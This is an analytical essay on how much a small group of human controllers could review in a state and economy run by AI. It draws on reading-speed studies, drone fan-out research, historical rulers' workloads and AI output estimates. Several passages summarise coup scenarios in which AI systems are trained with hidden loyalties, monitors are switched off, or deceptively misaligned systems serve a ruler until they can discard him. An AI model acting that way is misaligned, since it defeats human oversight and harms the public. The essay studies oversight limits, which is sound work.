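# How much a small group could oversee in a state and economy run by AI

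## Who are the controllers, and what would they have to oversee?

Rulers have always governed through soldiers, tax officials, engineers and clerks, who carry out their orders or fail to. In the past few years, researchers have begun to ask what would change if AI systems did that work. If a country's army, ministries and factories ran on AI, a handful of people could in principle control it without anyone else's cooperation. But their time would still be limited, and the systems acting in their name would produce far more than anyone could read.

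### The scenario

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even a dictator needs other people to use force, run the administration and keep the economy producing, so those people always hold some power. AI that outperformed human experts would, they argue, end this dependence. A head of state could staff the army and ministries with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that other institutions then bought. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

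Forethought estimates that if AI systems came to match the human brain in computing efficiency, an AI company could afford to run between 1 million and 10 billion copies by 2030. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by a factor of ten thousand. Each copy would work around the clock, almost five times the hours of an American employee. Even 1 million copies would give each of five rulers 200,000 subordinates.

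The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a piece of fiction with footnotes that Alex Kastner published in October 2025, describes a takeover from inside a company. By July 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers, and a model called Agent-3 does most of its research. People see little of the work. AI monitors check it and pass anything suspicious up to people on the security and alignment teams. (Passing a matter up to a person instead of settling it at a lower level is called *escalation*.) The chief executive uses a hunt for spies as a pretext to get some of the monitors switched off. His own copies of Agent-3 then retrain the company's systems on doctored data, so that the next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's rules but actually works for him. The government sets up an oversight committee,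 but by then the systems whose conduct it votes on already serve one of its members. Their successor, Agent-5, spreads through the economy, the government and the military. By the end, the chief executive makes the decisions, although the president still holds office.

The AI Futures Project's team guesses that the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI is between 2% and 20%, assuming the AI systems do not take over themselves. No government is run by AI yet. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) wrote in May, in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, that AI had still not fundamentally transformed the US executive branch. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), cites a government inventory of 3,611 uses of AI across that branch in April, about half of them in operation or on trial. A "use" may be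 anything from a search tool to a system that rules on claims, so the count shows how widely AI is used but not much about how much authority it has.

*Controllers* are the few people with final authority over the AI systems. In Kastner's story that is one man, even if the committee believes otherwise. Forethought has in mind company executives, heads of state and military officials. They face much the same problem of oversight whether they gained their authority by coup or by ordinary appointment. Forethought expects that a coup leader who had replaced even his closest allies with loyal AI could act "entirely according to their own will". For that to be true, his will would have to determine what happens in millions of matters he has never heard of.

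### What disappears with the human staff

Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a general used to being obeyed, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who once worked in the US Justice Department, retells the remark in a lecture to make a point about staff. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) says that career officials slow down, misread or quietly resist directives, or do not know what the president wants.

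Having to rely on other people slows a ruler down, but it often protects everyone else, and several writers have tried to list the protections that would be lost without it. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) names soldiers who refuse to fire on civilians, employees who quit, whistleblowers, and the layers of managers a leader must work through, who each learn what he is doing. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public because insiders spoke up. They add that human slowness gives courts time to step in. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries about too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could operate a drone army without needing anyone else to agree.

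Controllers who wanted obedience would not regret losing staff who refused orders. But the same staff also noticed when things were going wrong, which any ruler needs. In Fisher's most famous example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, received a satellite warning of American missiles in 1983, judged it mistaken and reported it as a false alarm. Petrov had no launch order to refuse, so his case is a better example of noticing an error than of refusing to launch, which is how Fisher presents it.

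Fraud cases give a rough idea of how much of this noticing ordinary employees do. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases of people defrauding their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. A news summary, Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), adds that 43% of the frauds came to light after a tip, so employees' tips exposed a little under a quarter of the cases. But the typical fraud ran for twelve months before anyone caught it, and the sample leaves out frauds that were never caught. The culprits were also staff, and an organisation with no employees would have none who could defraud it. Customers and vendors supplied another 32% of the tips, and such an organisation would still have some of these outside informants, at least while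 its customers and vendors were people.

Designers could try to make AI systems notice and report problems, as human staff did. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI might automatically report abuses to Congress, though they expect its makers to build it for obedience and secrecy by default. Controllers have good reason to want errors reported to themselves, and the monitors in Kastner's story do this until somebody disables them. But a report is of little use to a ruler who has no time to read it. In a human bureaucracy, people several layers down caught and corrected most mistakes without taking any of the ruler's time. Once those people are gone, the controllers are the only humans left in the system to notice mistakes.

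### Outputs, actions and decisions

The controllers would have to oversee AI *models*, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data. A model reads and writes in *tokens*, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Forethought cites a measurement that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 117 tokens a second in January 2025, or about 88 words. Fast human readers read fewer than ten words a second, so one copy of a model that is now old wrote about nine times faster than a fast reader could read.

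An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a database, a browser or a payment system, to carry out a task over many steps. Suppose an agent buys truck tyres for the army. It reads the stock records, forecasts how many tyres the trucks will wear out by spring, looks up the prices and delivery records of six suppliers, and drafts a two-page recommendation. The forecast, the price comparison, the recommendation and the agent's working notes are all *outputs*, meaning anything a model produces, and so far they have changed nothing outside the computer.

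Then the agent chooses to buy 4,000 tyres from the second-cheapest supplier, because the cheapest one delivers late. That is a *decision*, a choice among options that determines one or more actions. The *actions* are the outputs that change something in the world: the agent places the order, commits the money, cancels the old supplier's contract and books warehouse space. Over the whole episode, the agent makes one decision, takes four actions and produces perhaps several hundred outputs.

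People can make oversight look feasible by counting decisions, or hopeless by counting outputs. Both counts are valid, but they measure different kinds of knowledge. A controller who approves a purchase based on a memo has reviewed the decision without learning whether the forecast behind it was sound. Actions that look like routine tidying up can also cause trouble. For example, a cancelled contract may have been the army's only source of winter tyres.

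If the agent completes the purchase and no controller looks at it, the controllers have *delegated* that matter. Whether they regret it depends largely on *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its controllers intend. A well-aligned agent buys the tyres the controllers would have chosen given the time, while a badly aligned one might buy something else and justify it in an equally persuasive memo.

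### The arithmetic of coverage

*Coverage* is the share of decisions or actions that a controller personally reviews. It follows from four quantities:

coverage = (controllers × review minutes per day) ÷ minutes per item ÷ items per day

The part before the last division is the controllers' *oversight bandwidth*, the number of items they can review in a day at a given depth. All the worked examples use the same reference group of five controllers, who each review for ten hours a day. Together they have 5 × 600 = 3,000 minutes of review time a day.

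Suppose, for illustration, that the army's agents place 10,000 orders a day. To review one order, a controller might spend three minutes reading only the memo, or half an hour checking it against the forecast and the suppliers' offers. A controller who trusted nothing would read everything the agent had read and written. If that came to 200,000 tokens, or 150,000 words, reading it at 250 words a minute would take 600 minutes, the controller's entire working day.

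| What the controller reads | Minutes per order | Orders reviewed per day by five controllers | Coverage of 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo | 3 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Memo, forecast and offers | 30 | 100 | 1% |
| The agent's full record | 600 | 5 | 0.05% |

These figures overstate how much the controllers could review. Ten hours of pure review leave no time for setting policy, meeting one another or dealing with a crisis. The formula also assumes that the five divide the orders among themselves and never read the same one, so each sees only a fifth of what the group reviews and has to trust the other four on the rest. Requiring two of them to sign every order would halve the coverage, and if all five insisted on reading every order, they would get through no more than one person could.

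Coverage has another weakness as a measure. It weighs every item equally, so a tyre order counts as much as an order to mobilise. Ten percent coverage that included all the dangerous decisions would be better than 50% that missed them, provided somebody could tell in advance which ones were dangerous.

### The size of the gap and the transfer of power

No ruler of a large state has ever personally reviewed more than a small fraction of what the state did. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most diligent president can attend to 20 or perhaps 30 major issues, in a government of nearly 3 million employees. If each of those employees settled one matter a day, the reference group would have 0.06 seconds for each matter.

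The size of the shortfall and its effect on who holds power are separate questions. Measuring the shortfall is mostly a matter of counting how many items the systems would generate and how many the controllers could examine, and whether the gap is growing. The second question is whether the shortfall gives real power to the AI systems. In this condition, called *de facto AI autonomy*, the systems determine what happens although people keep the formal right to decide. People disagree about what would count as evidence of it, and even a huge shortfall does not establish it.

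Rozenshtein expects AI to make the bureaucracy follow a president's wishes more closely than any human staff ever did, even though the president would personally review almost none of its decisions. He imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts that serves as a "cognitive proxy" throughout the government, applying the president's preferences to wetlands permits and organic labels that the president has never thought about. This works only if the proxy has learned the right preferences and acts on them.

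The AI Futures Project's story depends on the same condition, and the group admits in its closing notes that this is awkward. In the plot, alignment has to succeed so that the systems serve the chief executive, but their goals also have to be hard to check so that nobody catches him. If outsiders cannot tell what those goals are, neither can he. According to the notes, a chief executive served by loyal AI would look basically identical from the outside to one whom the AI is using until it can discard him. Forethought also allows that a coup carried out with deceptively misaligned systems might succeed for a while before the systems took power for themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt such a coup have to trust the AI because they cannot easily use other humans to keep it in check.

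Some accounts hold that controllers could lose control to AI without a rebellion, because those who insist on reviewing decisions will lose ground to rivals who don't, and will choose to hand over one matter after another. The strength of that pressure depends partly on how far careful review sets a controller back, and so on how many decisions a person can properly review in a day.

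## How many decisions can one person review in a day?

Reviewing a decision means reading about it, thinking it over and saying yes or no. Psychologists have measured how fast people read and how fast they choose, though choosing is harder to measure. Engineers have tested how many drones or missiles one operator can look after, and historians have counted the papers that reached rulers who tried to decide nearly everything themselves.

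### Reading and choosing

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people fall between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a controller who did nothing but read for ten hours would get through about 143,000 words, and the five together about 714,000.

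Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute is best treated as a ceiling, and nobody could review at that speed for long. That figure comes from people reading a text from start to finish. A controller checking a tyre purchase also has to stop, go back to the forecast, compare it with last year's figures and consider what the memo leaves out.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, propose a different kind of limit. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They work out how many different things a person doing a task could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the result. For instance, an advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes a second. English is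 so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second. How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because the text comes out the same.

Zheng and Meister find similar rates in very different activities. A professional player of the video game StarCraft manages about 10 bits a second. People picking the right response to a signal in laboratory tests manage about 5. The senses take in around a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister consider the size of that gap an unsolved problem in brain science.

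Faster hands would not help a person review many more decisions. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record-holder took about 5.5 seconds to absorb the position, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, and roughly seven more to make the moves. Zheng and Meister argue that if finger speed were the bottleneck, studying the cube would take far less time than solving it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to brain implants. An implant with more electrodes can record more signals, but the brain may still be slow to form the next choice, so better implants probably would not free controllers from this limit.

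Zheng and Meister estimate that people read at 28 to 45 bits a second, so the 10 bits is not a cap on how much a person can read or understand. It also doesn't usefully limit the number of approvals. A yes or no carries at most one bit, so a controller working at 10 bits a second could in theory give 360,000 approvals in ten hours. Those approvals would be worthless, because the work of a good decision is finding out which answer is right. Like coverage, the measure doesn't reflect how important each choice is.

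The bit count is more useful for measuring how much a controller steers by approving things. If she approves 99 items in every 100, each answer is so predictable that it carries only about 0.08 bits on average. At that rate, 1,800 answers in a day add up to roughly 145 bits, about as much as the typist produces in fifteen seconds. A 300-word page of written instructions would carry about 1,500 bits. A controller who spends the day saying yes therefore tells her systems very little about what she wants, even if she catches the occasional bad order.

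### Reviews per day at three depths

The table divides the ten-hour day into reviews of three different lengths.

| Depth of review | Time per item | Most words she could read | One controller, per day | Five controllers, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | 20 seconds | about 80 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Short brief | 5 minutes | about 1,200 | 120 | 600 |
| Full case | 2 hours | about 28,600 | 5 | 25 |

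Eighty words are enough to give the supplier, price and quantity for the army's tyre order. From these, a controller could catch an order for four million tyres that should have been four thousand. In five minutes she could learn that the agent passed over the cheapest supplier because it delivers late, and ask how late. She would need about the full two hours to open the delivery records, test the forecast and discover that the agent is about to cancel the contract that supplies all the army's winter tyres.

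A controller would divide the day among different depths of review. One might review two full cases (four hours), 60 briefs (five hours) and 180 glances (one hour), or 242 items in all. Five controllers on that schedule would review 1,210 items a day.

The table doesn't include time for moving from one item to the next. If changing subjects took 30 seconds, a controller's glances would fall from 1,800 a day to 720 and her briefs from 120 to 109, while the number of full cases would hardly change. Shallow review is therefore the most likely to fall short of its theoretical rate. The table also doesn't account for any loss of attention over the day, although reviewers tend to notice less as the volume grows.

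### Machines that mostly run by themselves

Controllers need not wait for papers to arrive one at a time. They could watch over agents that work on their own and step in now and then, as an operator does with a group of drones. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle in this way *fan-out*. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed the measure in the early 2000s. It depends on how long an operator can leave a machine alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level (neglect time) and how long she then has to spend on it (interaction time):

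fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a controller can leave each purchasing agent alone for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes with it, she can handle 60 ÷ 5 = 12 agents, and the group of five can handle 60.

If better agents can run for 595 minutes before they need five minutes of attention, fan-out rises tenfold, to 120 for one controller and 600 for the group. Each controller still carries out 120 five-minute reviews a day, as she did with 12 agents, but each review now has to cover almost ten hours of an agent's work instead of 55 minutes. Fan-out measures how much work can go on under her, and it grows because she checks each agent's work less often. It also grows if she lowers her standard for acceptable performance, since she can then leave every agent alone for longer.

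Even if its assumptions hold, the formula gives too high a number. For a 2007 paper in the journal *Human Factors*, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 self-flying missiles in a simulator and redirect them in flight to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, performance dropped on three measures, and people lost track of what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic control, where performance falls in a similar way when a controller has 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. They also found that people did markedly worse once they were busy for more than about 70% of the time. If that threshold applied to reading briefs, one person should plan on reviewing 84 a day instead of 120.

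In 2008, Cummings and Paul Mitchell explained why operators handle fewer vehicles than the simple formula predicts. The formula assumes that the operator is free and paying attention whenever a machine needs help. In practice, machines sometimes wait because several need help at once, or because the operator has to remind herself what a vehicle was doing or hasn't noticed a problem. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time to the interaction time, making fan-out equal to neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1. For the purchasing agents, an average wait of five minutes would cut fan-out from 12 to 6.5.

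In a simulation of unmanned aircraft, the correction to the simple formula lowered predicted capacity by up to 67%, and operators' failure to notice problems caused the most delay. Even when the aircraft carried on unless the operator objected, capacity was 36% lower than the simple formula predicted. Controllers who kept a veto over their AI systems would be in much the same position as those operators, because they would have to notice a problem before they could use the veto.

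One person can direct many more machines by giving orders to groups instead of attending to each machine. In field exercises for DARPA, the US military's research agency, a single commander directed a swarm of more than 100 ground robots and small drones. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and reported in 2023 that it passed the overload threshold only for short spells. The commander gave groups orders such as surrounding a building, and software worked out which robot went where, so the commander did not review each robot's decisions.

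All these figures come from vehicles, which fail in fairly visible ways. An operator can see that a drone has left its course, but an AI purchasing agent that has misjudged winter demand for tyres may look normal until the first snow. This makes neglect time hard even to measure for office work.

### How much agent work people direct now

The best current evidence on people who direct AI agents all day comes from OpenAI's staff, who use Codex, the company's agent for programming and, increasingly, other office work. By June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), users at the 99th percentile inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents at once. Over a ten-hour day, that is an average of at least six agents working at a time.

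In a summary of the research paper *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Vaughan (2026) gives a median of 2.5 agent-hours a day for OpenAI workers on 11 June, compared with 71 hours at the 99th percentile. Of these workers, 28.6% regularly oversaw five or more agents at once. In the paper itself, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report that just over 10% of all Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. They warn that OpenAI is an unusually favourable place for agents, because its staff know the models well, face no limits on use and learn tricks from one another.

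OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a newer figure for a whole department. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. Use varied widely between people here too. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

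If each of the five controllers worked like OpenAI's heaviest users in June 2026, the group would direct 300 agent-hours of work a day, about as much as 38 employees working eight-hour shifts. That would not be enough to staff a small town hall. Reviewing the work would be harder than directing it, and OpenAI measured only how long agents ran, not how much of their output people read. The median researcher at the company produced 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Reading speed can't have risen that much, so people must have been reading a much smaller share of what their agents wrote.

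Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a growing number of the heaviest users who feel mentally exhausted from supervising several fast-moving agents at once. Those are anecdotes, but they fit what Cummings and Guerlain saw in people who were busy too much of the time.

How many agents a person can direct depends on how often the agents need help. OpenAI found that someone had intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If an agent runs for six hours and needs a single five-minute intervention, the fan-out formula allows 72 such agents per person, but the research organisation as a whole ran about three per person. Part of the gap arises because people also have to choose the tasks, describe them and judge the results, some tasks need many interventions, and researchers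 have other things to do. OpenAI says that its staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that agents do very little of the high-level planning.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, similarly reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of its research with humans still involved, but that research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

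People were still giving attention to 88% of the changes, which suggests both that they had not yet lost touch with the work and that the agents needed their attention to succeed. When the agents stop needing it, the laboratory will save a lot of time, but its staff will lose their main practical reason for looking at the work. Controllers who wanted to keep looking at the work of strong agents would have to set aside time for it deliberately.

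### Rulers who tried to read everything

Some rulers have tried to settle much of their state's business in person, and several left good records. The most diligent handled a few dozen papers a day, and fifty or sixty on busy days. The busy-day figure is about half of the 120 short briefs in the table, and most of these rulers had officials who had already done some of the sorting.

Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598 over lands stretching from the Netherlands to Peru, preferred to do business in writing rather than in person. The historian Geoffrey Parker, who studied the king's papers, writes in *The Grand Strategy of Philip II* (1998) that more than 1,250 petitions arrived for his attention in March 1571, over forty a day. Between August 1583 and December 1584 there were some 16,000, or about thirty a day. At forty a day, spending fifteen minutes on each petition would have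 filled a ten-hour day and left no time for dispatches from generals and ambassadors. About a dozen councils sent him summaries with recommendations, private secretaries such as Mateo Vázquez sorted his papers, and in the 1580s a small committee of ministers began to screen what reached him. Philip still worked late into the night, writing notes in the margins and correcting his secretaries' wording.

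The usual result was delay. His officials joked that they hoped death would come from Spain, since they would then live for ever. Parker also partly blames the king's methods for the failure of the Armada, the fleet he sent against England in 1588. Philip planned the invasion from his desk. The fleet was to meet the Duke of Parma's army on the Flemish coast and escort it across the Channel, but the king never settled how the two would join up, and he dismissed Parma's warnings about this. When the fleet anchored off Calais, the army had not yet embarked. Philip's planning shows that a reviewer can spend many hours on the details of a plan and still miss the most important one.

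The Yongzheng emperor, who ruled China from 1722 to 1735, probably came closest to reviewing reports without a filter. His father had let a small number of trusted officials bypass the regular bureaucracy and write to him directly in sealed reports called palace memorials. Yongzheng extended the privilege to more than a thousand people. By his own account, he read twenty or thirty memorials a day, sometimes fifty or sixty, and answered them alone. Sixty in ten hours would have given him ten minutes for each. Many of his replies were little more than a note that he had read the report, while others were long scoldings.

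Even Yongzheng saw only a small part of the business of an empire of well over 100 million people. Routine matters went through a separate channel, in which the Grand Secretariat, a central office of senior officials, drafted his replies. The memorial writers also did some filtering when they chose what to report. Late in his reign, Yongzheng began to rely on a small group of ministers that grew into the Grand Council, which his successors relied on to draft their edicts.

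Philip Kuhn's *Soulstealers* (1990) shows what could go wrong when an emperor did take a personal interest. In 1768, rumours spread that sorcerers were cutting off men's braids to steal their souls. The Qianlong emperor, Yongzheng's son, suspected a plot against the dynasty and used the palace memorials to press his governors for arrests. The governors' men tortured beggars and wandering monks into confessing, and the governors sent him the confessions. When senior councillors questioned the prisoners again, the confessions proved unreliable, and after some months the emperor called off the hunt. He had read the reports closely, but his subordinates had written them to suit him. Careful reading would protect controllers no better if the AI systems that wrote their briefs had learned to tell them what they liked to hear.

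Stalin's government left an even fuller record. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, dealt with roughly 3,000 matters in a typical year of the early 1930s, or about eight a day. The economist Paul Gregory, who used its files after the Soviet archives opened, describes in *The Political Economy of Stalinism* (2004) an agenda that ran from grain collection and foreign currency down to the allocation of individual vehicles. Members settled many items by telephone or by passing a ballot round, and by the end of the decade they rarely met as a full committee. Stalin's secretary, Alexander Poskrebyshev, controlled what reached his desk.

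Gregory attributes the trivia to officials who sent even small questions upwards because they didn't want to answer for a mistake. As Stalin punished more people for wrong decisions, they left more decisions to him. He complained about this in a letter from his summer holiday, telling Lazar Kaganovich, his deputy in Moscow, that he would not read some drafts on educational institutions, that the paper was piling up to his chest, and that Kaganovich should decide for himself. The economy had far more products than any committee could discuss, so the ministries and planning offices had to settle nearly everything else.

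During the Second World War, Stalin chaired a State Defence Committee that issued almost 10,000 decrees in a little over four years, or six or seven a day. Oleg Khlevniuk's *Stalin: New Biography of a Dictator* (2015) describes how colleagues such as Molotov, Beria and Mikoyan ran whole sectors of the war economy with some independence. After the war Stalin withdrew further from economic matters and concentrated on foreign policy, the security services and ideology. He had less strength and took long holidays, but he could still dismiss or arrest any of the men who did the work.

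During the terror of 1937 and 1938, Stalin and his closest associates signed 383 lists of people for the secret police to condemn, most of them to death. The lists held more than 40,000 names, and on some days Stalin and Molotov approved thousands. At 20 seconds a name, 3,000 names would take almost 17 hours, so they cannot have considered each case. Yet the lists accounted for well under a tenth of the roughly 680,000 executions. Regional panels of three officials sentenced most of the other victims without Stalin seeing their names. Moscow set quotas for the panels, and local police chiefs often asked to raise them. In November 1938 Stalin ended the mass operations with a single order, and the panels stopped work. He had reviewed only a tiny share of individual cases but had kept the power to start and stop the whole campaign.

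President Lyndon Johnson personally chose many of the fixed targets for Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. He chose them mostly at his Tuesday lunches with the secretaries of state and defence and his national security adviser. The historian David Humphrey counted about 160 such lunches during Johnson's presidency. Commanders in the Pacific proposed targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff forwarded a selection, and civilian officials narrowed it further. For each target, Johnson considered its military value, the risk to pilots, the likely civilian deaths and the danger of drawing China or the Soviet Union into the war. In the early months, a weekly package might hold only a handful of targets, few enough to come close to the two-hour case.

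This attention had drawbacks. No general attended the lunches regularly until late 1967, and since there were often no proper minutes, officials sometimes left unsure what the president had decided. Pilots had to wait for clear weather over an approved target even when the sky was clear over others. Johnson also reviewed much less of the bombing than people tend to think. American aircraft flew more than 300,000 attack sorties in the campaign, and most were armed reconnaissance, in which pilots searched roads, railways and rivers for trucks, trains and boats and chose what to hit. Johnson sensibly spent his time on the targets most likely to start a bigger war and left most of the bombing to people he never met.

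Barack Obama had similar control over drone strikes. Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that he approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia and the riskier ones in Pakistan, about a third of the total. More than a hundred security officials met by video link to review suspects' biographies and recommend names to him. Even so, the first strike he authorised in Yemen, in December 2009, killed two neighbouring families as well as its target. He read a far smaller share of the public's letters. His staff picked ten a day for him out of roughly 10,000 letters and messages.

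Rozenshtein's estimate that a diligent president can attend to 20 or 30 major issues fits this pattern, although he means issues that stay open for months, each made up of many separate decisions. When a large batch of separate decisions arrives at once, a president has to find a way to avoid reviewing each one. In December 2024 Joe Biden shortened the sentences of nearly 1,500 people in a single day. Spending five minutes on each would have taken him more than twelve ten-hour days. He and his aides later told the *New York Times* that he had approved the criteria for choosing the prisoners and had not gone through every name. Those who qualified included Michael Conahan, a former Pennsylvania judge who had taken money in a scheme that sent children to private detention centres. Pennsylvania's governor, a fellow Democrat, said publicly that Biden had got it wrong.

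## How much would an AI-run state and economy put before its rulers?

Officials wrote the papers that Philip II and Stalin read, so the amount put before these rulers could grow only as fast as officials could write. AI systems write far faster. No state runs on AI yet, so we can only estimate what one would produce, and there are two rough ways to do so. One starts from the text that AI systems already process and the number of agents that the world's chips could run. The other starts from the cases that a large government handles today.

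### Tokens

In May 2026, Google said its products processed a total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 105 trillion a day, which is roughly 79 trillion words. Reading at full speed for ten hours a day, the five controllers would together need about 300,000 years to read one day's text.

The total includes uses such as the AI summaries in Google's search results, which have little to do with running a state. Google's model interfaces, which other companies use to connect its models to their own software, are a closer comparison. They processed about 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By the third quarter the rate was nearly 32 billion, up from 7 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The third-quarter rate amounts to about 46 trillion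 tokens a day.

Most of the tokens an agent processes are text it is rereading, because the model goes back over everything it has read and written so far before each new step. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a test of AI hardware, replays real programming sessions of this kind that grow past 100,000 tokens. The chips store their earlier calculations, so rereading takes little computation, but a token count may still include the reread tokens.

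Suppose the army's tyre-buying agent built up its full record of 200,000 tokens over 50 steps of 4,000 tokens each. The model processes 4,000 tokens at the first step, 8,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last, for a total of 5.1 million over the 50 steps. Only 4% of those are new. The two-page memo, the only part written for a person, makes up about one in 4,000 of the tokens processed.

Real traffic shows the same pattern. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and that the agents were mostly rereading earlier text. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also describes agents' reuse of earlier text as extremely high. Google's published totals do not separate rereading from new text.

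If all the traffic through Google's interfaces consisted of tyre purchases like this one, 46 trillion tokens a day would cover about 9 million purchases, each with one decision. That is still an enormous number for five people, but it is five million times smaller than the token count. A count of what agents do would be more useful than either, but AI companies have published little data of that kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a step towards providing it, since one of its three proposed measures is how well people oversee the actions of AI agents.

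### Agents

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has instead estimated the number of agents, counting each continuously running session of a leading model as one agent (Li and Bye 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, whose supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch therefore took projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips they would be enough for, and multiplied by the number of agents that one chip can run at once.

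Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists the answer as between 33 million and 171 million agents running at the same time. An agent works 168 hours a week and a full-time employee about 40, so Li and Bye equate this to the working hours of 140 million to 700 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

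These figures cover the whole world's supply of hardware and assume it does nothing but run agents. Companies also use chips to train new models and run experiments. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume conservatively that only 20% of the computing serves paying customers. The same share would leave 7 million to 34 million agents. Slow construction of data centres could delay them further. But software and chip design keep raising the number of agents a given amount of hardware can run. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

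In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's hardware could match on the tasks that AI could already do. It calculated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so on that basis GPT-5 was doing the work of 80 million people. But in tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour. That gave only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch settled on 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true number lay between 400,000 and about 300 million.

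The 2025 estimate covered one company and the 2026 estimate covers the world's new chips, so the difference between them is not a growth rate. The most useful number for oversight in the 2025 estimate is the tenfold range in tokens for an hour's work. Two agents can do the same amount of work and make the same number of decisions while one produces ten times as much text.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes fewer but much faster agents. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times the speed of human thought, using 6% of the company's computing power. The projection depends on large gains in efficiency, and the copies do AI research, not administration. In working hours, a million such copies would match about 210 million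 full-time employees, which is within Epoch's range.

The agents' speed matters as well as their number. While a controller spent five minutes reading a brief about one of these copies, the copy would do more than four hours' worth of human thinking. If the five controllers met every morning, each copy would do the equivalent of 50 days of non-stop human thought between meetings. In that time it might make a long series of decisions, each building on the one before, so reversing an early one would mean undoing everything after it.

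### What one government handles today

American public bodies publish unusually detailed figures on their workload. The table gives rounded annual totals from recent years, mostly 2023 and 2024, and daily averages based on a 365-day year.

| What arrives | Per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, under its traditional plan | 1.1 billion | 3 million |
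| Federal tax returns and related forms | 266 million | 730,000 |
| Calls to the emergency number, 911 | 240 million | 660,000 |
| Customs entries for imported goods | 40 million | 110,000 |
| Background checks on gun buyers | 28 million | 77,000 |
| New Social Security claims, including disability | 8 million | 22,000 |
| Federal contract actions (new contracts, orders and changes) | 6 million | 16,000 |
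| Banks' and other firms' reports of suspicious transactions | 4.7 million | 13,000 |

These add up to about 4.6 million matters a day. The figures for 911 calls, contract actions and Social Security claims are the roughest. The list leaves out most of what state and local governments do, including schools, driving licences, unemployment benefits and nearly all criminal trials.

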